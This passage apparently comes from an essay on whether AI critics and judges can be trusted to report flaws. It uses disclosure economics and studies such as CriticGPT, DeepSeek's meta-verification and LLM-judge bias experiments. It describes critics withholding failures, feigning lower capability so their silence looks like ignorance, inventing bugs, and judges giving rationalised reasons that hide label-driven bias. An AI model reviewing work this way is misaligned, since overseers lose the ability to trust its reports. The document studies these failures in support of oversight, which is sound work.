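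The listener also has to be suspicious enough, and the models in the persuasion game may not have been. In its larger version, with 24 attributes, senders typically left out at least half of them, weighted by importance. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, acting as receivers, gave estimates of the omitted attributes that were on average close to what they would have expected before hearing anything. Lowering those estimates somewhat would have made sense if the senders were leaving out bad news, though assuming the worst would have been an overreaction, because senders had to pay for each claim, which gave them an innocent reason to be brief.

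### When the speaker may simply not know

None of these economists wrote about AI critics, so applying their models to one is an extrapolation. The analogy fails for an open-ended review. A seller with a full box of apples can promise 100 and let buyers count them, so buyers can infer that a seller who stays quiet has fewer. A critic that reviews a sound patch has no comparable way to prove that the patch contains no serious flaw. It has nothing to report, and its silence looks the same as that of a critic that is hiding something. If the overseer assumed a serious hidden flaw whenever the critic reported nothing, it would reject all 700 sound answers in the earlier example.

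The developer can get closer to the apple seller's situation by asking a narrower question. Suppose the developer asks whether an ordinary employee can open the salary export, and the critic can attach a test that anyone can rerun. The critic can then prove either that the patch worked or that it failed. If the developer knows that the critic has a result but won't disclose it, the developer can infer that the patch failed.

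But the critic may not have a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In one of his explanations, as Smith presents it, a manager may have learned nothing and, if so, cannot prove it. Investors then cannot tell an uninformed manager from one withholding bad news. Uninformed managers have average prospects, so they raise the price investors will pay for a silent company, and managers with sufficiently bad news do better by staying silent too. The more likely it is that a manager knows nothing, the more bad news informed managers can withhold.

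A critic can benefit from the same excuse. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patches let ordinary employees see the salaries, and that the critic wants patches accepted. It discloses every test that a patch passes and withholds every failure. Sometimes it gets no result at all, perhaps because it did not think of the right test, and this happens equally often for sound and flawed patches. The developer then hears nothing about all 300 flawed patches and about some of the sound ones:

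| How often the critic gets a result | Flawed patches with no report | Sound patches with no report | Chance that silence hides a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 300 | 70 | 81% |
| 50% | 300 | 350 | 46% |
| 10% | 300 | 630 | 32% |

If the critic always gets a result, the developer can reject every patch on which it is silent without losing any sound ones. If it gets a result 90% of the time, the same policy rejects 70 sound patches, which may be acceptable for a payroll system. At 10%, the policy rejects 630 sound patches, and the developer learns almost nothing from the critic's silence, since 30% of the patches were flawed to begin with.

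Suspicion therefore works best against a critic that everyone knows to be good at the task. It should become more useful as critics improve, at least for narrow questions where the critic can prove either answer. But the developer has to know how often this critic would get a result on this kind of patch. If the critic can appear less capable than it is, its silence can still pass for a failure to find an answer. According to Smith, a cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling, and a critic trained to be brief may face a similar penalty for each comment it adds.

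Real managers are more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith notes that they often disclose bad news, and suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they delay. Overseers might create similar pressures by penalising a critic whenever a flaw it should have reported comes to light.

Grossman analyses a related remedy for qualities that are too costly to describe or verify. A seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers can treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. The company that supplies the critic could agree to pay for serious flaws in any patch the critic clears. Neither the penalty nor the warranty requires anyone to know the critic's reasons, but both depend on somebody eventually discovering the flaw. If employees read one another's salaries for years without telling anyone, neither takes effect.

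## Whether people can check each cited flaw

The calculations about silence were based on the assumption that checks eliminate every false accusation. The argument that a checked flaw is enough depends on the same assumption, because its first premise is that the check is independent and decisive. If people often confirm flaws that don't exist, the critic's reasons for citing them matter again. Experiments with summaries, code and mathematical proofs give some idea of how well people check cited flaws.

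### Eight critiques beside a summary

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to write down every criticism they could think of for a summary of a long text. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from three sources: a model, a person writing honestly, and the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. A different labeller handled each of the six combinations of summary source and help or no help.

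Labellers who had help found more to criticise in all three kinds of summary. For the model's summaries, help raised the share with at least one criticism from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The labellers edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted.

Saunders and colleagues warned that these results could not show whether labellers who had help were noticing real flaws in poor summaries or accepting misleading critiques of good ones. The summaries with hidden flaws allowed a partial test, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. These writers judged that help raised the detection rate from 27% to 45%. They also judged 71% of the criticisms from labellers with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those from labellers without help.

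The model's critiques did not make labellers noticeably worse at telling good criticisms from bad, but labellers weren't especially good at this without help. With the critiques, their valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The test covered only summaries that had a hidden flaw, so it doesn't measure how often labellers would accept an invented flaw in a sound summary.

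### CriticGPT and invented bugs

When OpenAI built CriticGPT two years later, it dealt with part of this problem by planting bugs in the training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

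A planted bug gives the person judging a critique something definite to look for. McAleese and colleagues explain that contractors may otherwise struggle to verify obscure claims or notice what a critique missed. Their data support this. Contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a bug that someone had described to them, but they often disagreed about which critique of ordinary bad code was better when they had no such description.

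Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. In one published example, it reviewed a short encryption program and warned that an import could clash with an outdated library and that the program discarded a tag needed to detect tampering. According to the caption, at least one of the comments describes a bug that doesn't exist. Most programmers would have to check the library's documentation to find out which.

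Longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more false alarms. OpenAI made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λn*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* sets how much extra length counts. A higher *λ* produces more thorough critiques with more spurious complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for collecting training data.

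In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI also had contractors revise CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. The revised critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but still more than people's own. Contractors could run the code and look things up, and they checked well enough to remove some of the bad comments. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing invented problems.

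Agreement with a critique is hard to interpret when nobody has planted a bug. OpenAI ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. Some of the difference arises because the first group includes only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Contractors accepting false claims could explain some of the rest, but nobody can say how much without known flaws to compare against.

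### Rewarding a verifier for issues that exist

A developer can also train one model to check another's critiques. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs. It trained a critic, which it called a verifier, to read a proof, list any issues and give a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs. If *s* is their score and *s′* the verifier's, the original reward was

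*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub>, with *R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

The first factor is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the mathematicians gave it a score of 0. The verifier also gives it 0, but cites a correct step as the flaw. Both factors in the reward formula equal 1, so the verifier earns the full reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether the listed issues exist, so training doesn't penalize the verifier for inventing them.

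DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, a second evaluation that asks whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's analyses on these points, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict their grades. It then added the meta-verifier's grade to the reward as a third factor:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

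Because the factors multiply, the verifier in the example now gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives its false complaint a 0. On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. The old verifier's scores had therefore been just as accurate, but its stated reasons were worse. The size of the improvement is less certain because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so the verifier may have learned partly to write what the meta-verifier accepts.

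Shao and colleagues say their method aims to make the verifier's identification of issues more faithful. But it doesn't test faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the meta-verifier never examines how the verifier reached its score. A verifier could judge a proof wrong because of its clumsy style, then find a real gap and still receive the full reward.

Meta-verification also checks the issues a verifier cites, and misses most omissions. It can expose an omission when the cited issue is too minor to support the score, as when the verifier gives a proof 0 and mentions only a misprint. But if the proof has two fatal gaps, either one justifies the score, and the verifier gets no more reward for reporting both. The payroll critique would pass meta-verification if the date error was serious enough to justify rejecting the patch. If the verifier gives a flawed proof 1 and lists no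 issues, it loses reward only because a mathematician has already found the flaw.

According to Shao and colleagues, reviewing issues already identified is easier than finding them, and models learn to do it from fewer examples. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek stopped using human annotators and relied on repeated verification and meta-verification to label new proofs. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

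### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements of both invented and missed issues. In part of the benchmark, models judge 888 model-written proofs in university and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts had checked every proof from beginning to end, marking fatal errors and errors that a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues scored each model twice. The first score counted only whether the model correctly judged the proof valid or invalid. For the second, a meta-verifier compared the model's explanation with the experts' analysis, including which errors it covered and where it located them.

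At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Across the 11 models tested, requiring a matching explanation lowered the share of correct rejections by an average of 12 percentage points.

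The meta-verifier in this benchmark can detect omissions because it can compare the critique with the experts' list of errors. This comparison is fairly easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human experts 97% of the time. An overseer using a critic on a new proof has no such list to compare against.

GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones. Nearly nine in ten of the invalid proofs each model accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete or badly connected argument. Kong and colleagues did not test whether the models had detected any of these errors without reporting them.

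The benchmark's makers also trained two versions of their own verifier, rewarding one only for correct verdicts and the other for good explanations as well. On 94 proofs that neither had seen in training, the first rejected 67% of the invalid proofs and the second 72%. The test is small, but it suggests that checking the stated reasons during training can also improve the verdicts.

### When an explanation takes the place of a check

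People can also skip the check because the explanation sounds right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants themselves. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

Newer results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow advice, but the study found no sign that explanations helped them recognise bad advice.

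*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. They were about as confident in these wrong answers as in the right ones. Several said they judged an answer partly by how well ChatGPT explained it. Checking sources worked better. Participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four other cases they checked the sources and still agreed with the wrong answer.

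These studies mostly concern explanations of a recommendation, whereas a critique can point to a specific fault that somebody can test. That difference could matter a great deal. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), nobody accepted the AI system's wrong answers when the explanation made its mistakes obvious, while participants who saw ordinary written explanations accepted some. The authors caution that the analysis was exploratory and that a larger group might not do as well. Still, the result supports their view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and rely on AI less blindly when checking is easy.

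In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what a fact-checking assistant should show people who are judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are accurate. An AI rater alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Replacing its judgements with people's on the 280 sentences where it was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the assistant showed those people search results and quoted evidence. When it also showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, people relied on it too much.

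For the payroll patch, this suggests giving the developer the January file and a test to run, but not the critic's score or its claim that the bug is serious. However, the best display may change over time. As DeepMind's raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

### What developers do with AI comments

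Outside experiments, developers are free to ignore a critic. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied AI review tools on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers made the changes requested in 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that human reviewers proposed.

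Other figures look much better. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers had marked as resolved 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from OpenAI's Codex. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko, but points out that closing a comment thread, applying an edit and repairing the problem are three separate events. A developer can close a thread just to clear it away, or fix the problem and leave the thread open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and 114 of them ended with the developer accepting the criticism.

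None of these numbers measures how often developers checked a claim. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 85% to 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, so there is usually no record of what the developer thought. The researchers sampled 383 cases in which people discussed a proposed change but didn't adopt it. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of them, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way. Adoption and resolution rates therefore don't establish whether the cited flaws were real.

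Some comments also give developers nothing to check. Sun and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments, and it classed about 40% of those from the most widely used tool as summaries, praise or vague advice that raised no specific issue. That tool reviewed whole files at once. Tools that commented on particular lines led to changes more often, though they differed in other ways too.

A developer who can't check every cited flaw might start with the ones the critic calls serious. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that severity labels were a weak guide when one model reviewed another's work. The reviewing model labelled 70.0% of its correct findings "Major" or "Critical", but also 54.7% of its false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real flaws, because the researchers counted a finding as false if the defect predated the work under review.

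### How much a check can settle

How far the first premise holds depends on the kind of claim. Suppose four critics object to different things about the payroll system:

| Objection | Check | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The export leaves out 31 January | Run it and open the file | Whether the company wanted the file to end on the 30th |
| A proof that the totals always balance skips a case | Work through the case | Whether the gap is fatal or easily filled |
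| The export breaks the company's privacy policy | Read the clause that the critic quotes | Whether another clause allows an exception |
| The code will be hard to maintain | Ask experienced developers | Most of the question |

Running the code shows what it does, if the test is right, but developers still have to decide whether that behaviour is a flaw. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers defended the existing code as intentional in 112 cases and called the AI's comment incorrect in 67. In one discussion, an AI reviewer flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people who can't run the code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and critiques did not help them significantly.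 The critics had probably failed to find the bugs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people can check a correct critique by reading alone.

A mathematician can often establish that a step in a proof leaves something out without settling whether the omission matters. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, harmless notation and different ways of saying the same thing as serious errors. Checking only whether the proof left out a detail would have confirmed many of these complaints. The checker also has to apply a standard for how much detail a proof needs, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does when it assesses whether the issues justify the score.

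A quoted passage makes it easy to confirm what a document says in one place, but it helps less when the claim depends on the rest of the document or on other sources. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, most of the model critiques that labellers used were about omissions from a summary. A labeller can confirm from a quotation that the original text contains the missing fact, but must still decide whether the summary needed it. Checking facts against the web is even harder. Unaided raters in Google DeepMind's study could search online, and their individual judgements were right 75% of the time.

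When a check is that loose, it matters who wrote the objection, as in the earlier example of two critics. For claims about maintainability or the importance of a piece of research, there may be no agreed answer to measure the check's error rate against.

In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that the critique caused the agreement, and the narrower range might be more accurate. But a detailed critique can influence a rating through the issues it chooses to raise, and checking each issue separately would not reveal that influence.

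## Whether critics leave out the reasons for their verdicts

A developer who has confirmed the date error in the payroll patch still doesn't know why the critic rejected the patch. Researchers can find out with a causal test. They hold the answers fixed, change a label that should be irrelevant, such as the author or the date, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the label helped to produce the verdict, and they check whether the label appears in the written reason, as it would in a faithful critique.

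Most of these experiments use models as judges, which either choose between two answers or accept or reject a single answer. Like a critic, a judge gives a verdict and a written reason, but it often praises the answer it chose instead of listing the other answer's flaws.

The test for omitted reasons comes from research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models biased towards an answer wrote reasoning that justified it without revealing the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint. Models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

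### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the test to judges and found the 30-point shift in GPT-4o's factual verdicts mentioned earlier. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer carried the newer date and in 42% when it carried the older one. Because the shift is the difference between these rates, changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the dates may have altered more than 30% of verdicts.

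The larger study that Marioriyad and colleagues published in 2026 covered six judges and six kinds of label: the answer's source and date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, under both arrangements of the labels. These are some of the results for dates:

| Judge | Task | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the date |
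|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Creative | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual | 37 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Creative | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two creative texts depended on their dates in at least 71 of 100 pairs, yet the reasons it gave never mentioned them. Dates may be relevant when judging factual answers, since one from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, but this hardly applies to fiction. Even if it did, the model could have given it as a reason.

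Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in more than half of its reasons for factual verdicts, but its verdicts still shifted more than GPT-4o's. Stating a reason does not remove the bias, but it lets an overseer see that the dates are affecting the verdicts and delete the dates from the prompt.

A judge's reasons can also mention something that had little or no effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual verdicts, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted those verdicts by only 3 points. With 100 pairs, a shift that small could easily be due to chance. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge, and no reason mentioned them.

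The format may have encouraged rationalisation because each judge had to write its choice before its reason. Language models produce text in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### Reasons given when the decision changed

Averaging mentions over every pair is a crude measure, because in many pairs the label doesn't affect the outcome and a reason that omits it may still be faithful. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore examined the reasoning only in cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They used a language model to suggest factors that might matter and to write two versions of each application, one emphasising the factor and one removing it. They counted a factor as a hidden bias if it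 significantly shifted decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

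Anyone who checked the debt ratio would have found it correct in both responses. The religious affiliation affected how much weight the model gave the ratio, and checking that the ratio is correct cannot reveal this.

The hidden biases in hiring were all between about 3 and 5 points, much smaller than the date effects. The models also often disclosed what influenced them. In 83% of the cases where the results list no hidden bias for a model and factor, the model cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden.

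### More recent judges

Letting a judge reason before it chooses makes it somewhat harder to sway. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges facing most kinds of bias test gave consistent verdicts 83% to 91% of the time without reasoning and 91% to 94% with it. Padded answers swayed them more often, but reasoning still raised consistency from 74% to 83%.

Newer judges sometimes disclose what influenced them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers with the same content, one of them decorated with source labels and citation markers. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. When a decorated answer won, all three judges nearly always mentioned its sources or citations in their written reasons.

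The judges presented the decorative citations as a merit, often calling the answer better supported or easier to verify. They may have mentioned the citations because these, unlike an author's age, sound like a respectable reason for a verdict. Once the bias was known, instructions to ignore citations could suppress it, but the stricter instructions also led judges to declare ties when one answer was better.

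How information reaches a model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 reasoning models, though not as judges. Each model could learn a user's leanings, such as political ones, from the user's message or from the output of a tool such as an email search. The researchers took the answers that followed those leanings and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference, because a model can mention a preference without saying that it will act on it.

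All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning affected each model differently and did not reliably remove the gap. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. If critics behave similarly, a critic that learns from a project's edit history that a trainee wrote the payroll patch may be less likely to say that this mattered than one that reads it in its instructions.

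Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. Before some reviews, they added a false note in which a domain expert claimed to have confirmed that the work had failed or had succeeded. They measured how often verdicts that were correct without the note became wrong with it. The rate reached 40% in the worst combination of judge and task, and averaged 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

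Some judges said openly what had changed their minds. One confirmed that an agent had correctly copied 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work and wrote that it deferred to the expert, which is a faithful reason. Another judge's reason looks like a rationalisation. The judge found that three text-editing macros (short recorded sequences of commands) met every stated requirement, then marked the agent down because two of them were not "meaningful", which the task had never required.

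For Sonnet 4.6, 67% of the harmful changes followed a pattern that Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. For Opus 4.7, the figure was 75%. This category doesn't measure how often judges were candid, because it includes both those that admitted deferring and those that gave the same evidence less weight without saying so. Deferring to an expert also isn't always a mistake. When the judge had been wrong without the note, the note corrected it 30% of the time.

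### When the influence is part of the answer

The label experiments show that judges leave out reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons, such as an author's age or an expert's note, are not flaws in the answer. The payroll critic left out a flaw in the code, and the experiments do not directly test whether critics do that.

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of speech and asked AI judges which version had better quality. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one specialised judge, UniSRM, preferred the padded version only 7% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet words for silence appeared in at most a few percent of the judges' written reasons. Judges mentioned repetition more often when clips repeated the same speech, with four of them mentioning it in 6% to 28% of their reasons.

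Unwanted silence is a defect in the recording itself, so this is some evidence that a flaw can influence a verdict without appearing in the critique. But it is a minor defect, and other judges reacted to it much less consistently. Huo and colleagues also searched for particular words in the critiques, and a judge that complained about "prosody", the rhythm and intonation of speech, may have been describing the pauses. They say they cannot tell from a missing word whether the model had represented the silence internally.

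### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

If critics tend to choose first and justify afterwards, one remedy is to make them commit to their evidence before they choose. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests this with five small open-weight models judging pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive method. There were five conditions:

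- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: it sees the correct labels.
- Flip: it sees the labels the wrong way round.
- Placebo: it sees a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-after: it decides with the wrong labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise its verdict.

For two paraphrases by the same model, "correct" and "wrong" are simply two ways of attaching the labels.

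Gemma 2 9B preferred the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels, and in all 1,000 when that summary was labelled as a language model's work. When the labels were swapped in the Flip condition, Gemma still preferred the first summary 800 times. A simple preference for one label doesn't explain both results, because it should have made Gemma switch to the other summary.

The study also measures how much explanations change when the verdict doesn't. It converts the explanations given with and without labels into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates

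drift = (1 − cos *θ*) / 2

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. Identical explanations have a drift of 0, and the maximum is 1. The reported averages are about 0.75 to 0.81, which the study interprets as substantial rewriting. But a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, meaning that the vectors point in partly opposite directions. That would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. When the researchers padded one summary instead of changing labels, the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18 for judges that chose directly. The high figures are therefore weak evidence about how far the explanations changed, and new wording can in any case express the same reason.

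The proposed remedy, "proof before preference", has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It cannot edit the notes afterwards.
2. It scores each summary using only those notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict.

Under this procedure, Gemma declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with the correct labels. In the Reveal-after condition, judges that chose directly reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they saw the correct labels, while judges that had fixed their evidence reversed 5% to 22%. Judges asked to consider the four criteria without fixing their evidence still reversed 76% to 82%.

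Ties were usually the right answer. Two people each compared 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. A procedure can therefore score well on the main tests by refusing to choose, and the tests do not show that it would pick the better summary when one was clearly better. The study also reports no confidence intervals and uses only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those that companies would use for serious review.

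Brown and colleagues tried a looser version on Sonnet 4.6. They made the model derive the task's requirements and cite specific evidence for each, but let it revise that evidence. The share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews lowered that share to 5%, but it also lowered the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

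Fixing the evidence makes the verdict match the written notes, so the critique is more faithful but not necessarily more complete. The payroll critic could still write notes about the date and leave out permissions, and its score would then reflect only the date error. An ordinary critic might have given the patch a surprisingly low score for such a small mistake, which could have prompted the developer to look further.

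### If only checked flaws count

Someone who thinks a checked flaw is enough can reply that a biased verdict does no harm if the overseer ignores it and acts only on flaws that pass a check. This works well in several of the cases above. The judge that deferred to the false note had found nothing wrong with the 200 customer records, so an overseer who ignored its verdict would have accepted the work. An overseer who compared the complaint about the macros with the task's instructions would have rejected the complaint. If a judge describes a real flaw but approves the work because an expert praised it, the overseer can still act on the flaw.

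The reply requires the overseer to ignore the verdict. It also assumes that the bias affects only the verdict, not which flaws the critic looks for or reports.

In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, an agent was supposed to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note, the judge used its tools 30 times, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When given a false note that the agent had met every requirement, the judge used its tools 11 times and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete. An overseer could have confirmed that concern without discovering that the analysis left out the real employees.

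At least two-thirds of the two Claude judges' harmful changes come from over-trust, and the rest include both invented evidence and searches that stopped too soon. But ignoring the verdict gives the least protection when a search stopped too soon. For example, a note that a senior engineer had approved the payroll patch might lead a critic to stop before trying the export button from an ordinary employee's account. The critique would then contain only the date error, and the developer could confirm that error without learning that the critic had stopped early because of the note.

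## Whether critics know of flaws they do not state

A critic that stops reviewing the payroll patch too soon and misses the permission hole could write the same critique as one that finds the hole and leaves it out.

### Choosing between two answers

Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. They trained a single model to write answers, judge whether an answer has flaws, and write critiques, and they used its judgments as evidence of what it had detected. They expected the model to be able to recognize the same mistakes in all three roles.

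The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between them:

- By verdict: the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- By critique: the model writes a critique of each answer, even if it considers the answer perfect. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins.

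The discrimination-critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers that these methods choose:

gap = quality of answers chosen by verdict − quality of answers chosen by critique

Both answers respond to the same question because otherwise a model could score well just by knowing which questions are hard.

Suppose a model writes two summaries of each of 100 texts. Both summaries are good in 20 pairs, both are flawed in another 20, and one is good in the remaining 60. The model recognises the flawed summary in 36 of these 60 pairs, but its critique names a real flaw in only 24 of them. When a method has no evidence about which summary is better, it picks at random and is right half the time.

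| Method | Good summaries chosen from the mixed pairs | Good summaries chosen in total |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 50 |
| Verdict | 36 + 12 = 48 | 68 |
| Critique | 24 + 18 = 42 | 62 |

The gap is 68 − 62 = 6 percentage points. The model recognised 12 flawed summaries without naming the flaw, but random picks got half of those pairs right anyway, so the gap includes only six of them.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on real summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might require that *a* is true, *b* is false or *c* is true, and a valid critique names a clause in which all three parts fail. The gap was negative on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading comprehension.

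The researchers repeated the measurements with five models of different capability. On summaries, more capable models wrote better critiques, but their verdicts improved about as much, so the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, though not on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close them in general.

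The summary result has a weakness because people's ratings were both the training data for the model's verdicts and the measure of which summary was better. If raters tended to mark down a certain style, a model that had learned this would score well on verdicts without knowing of any flaw.

### How a check can make the gap negative

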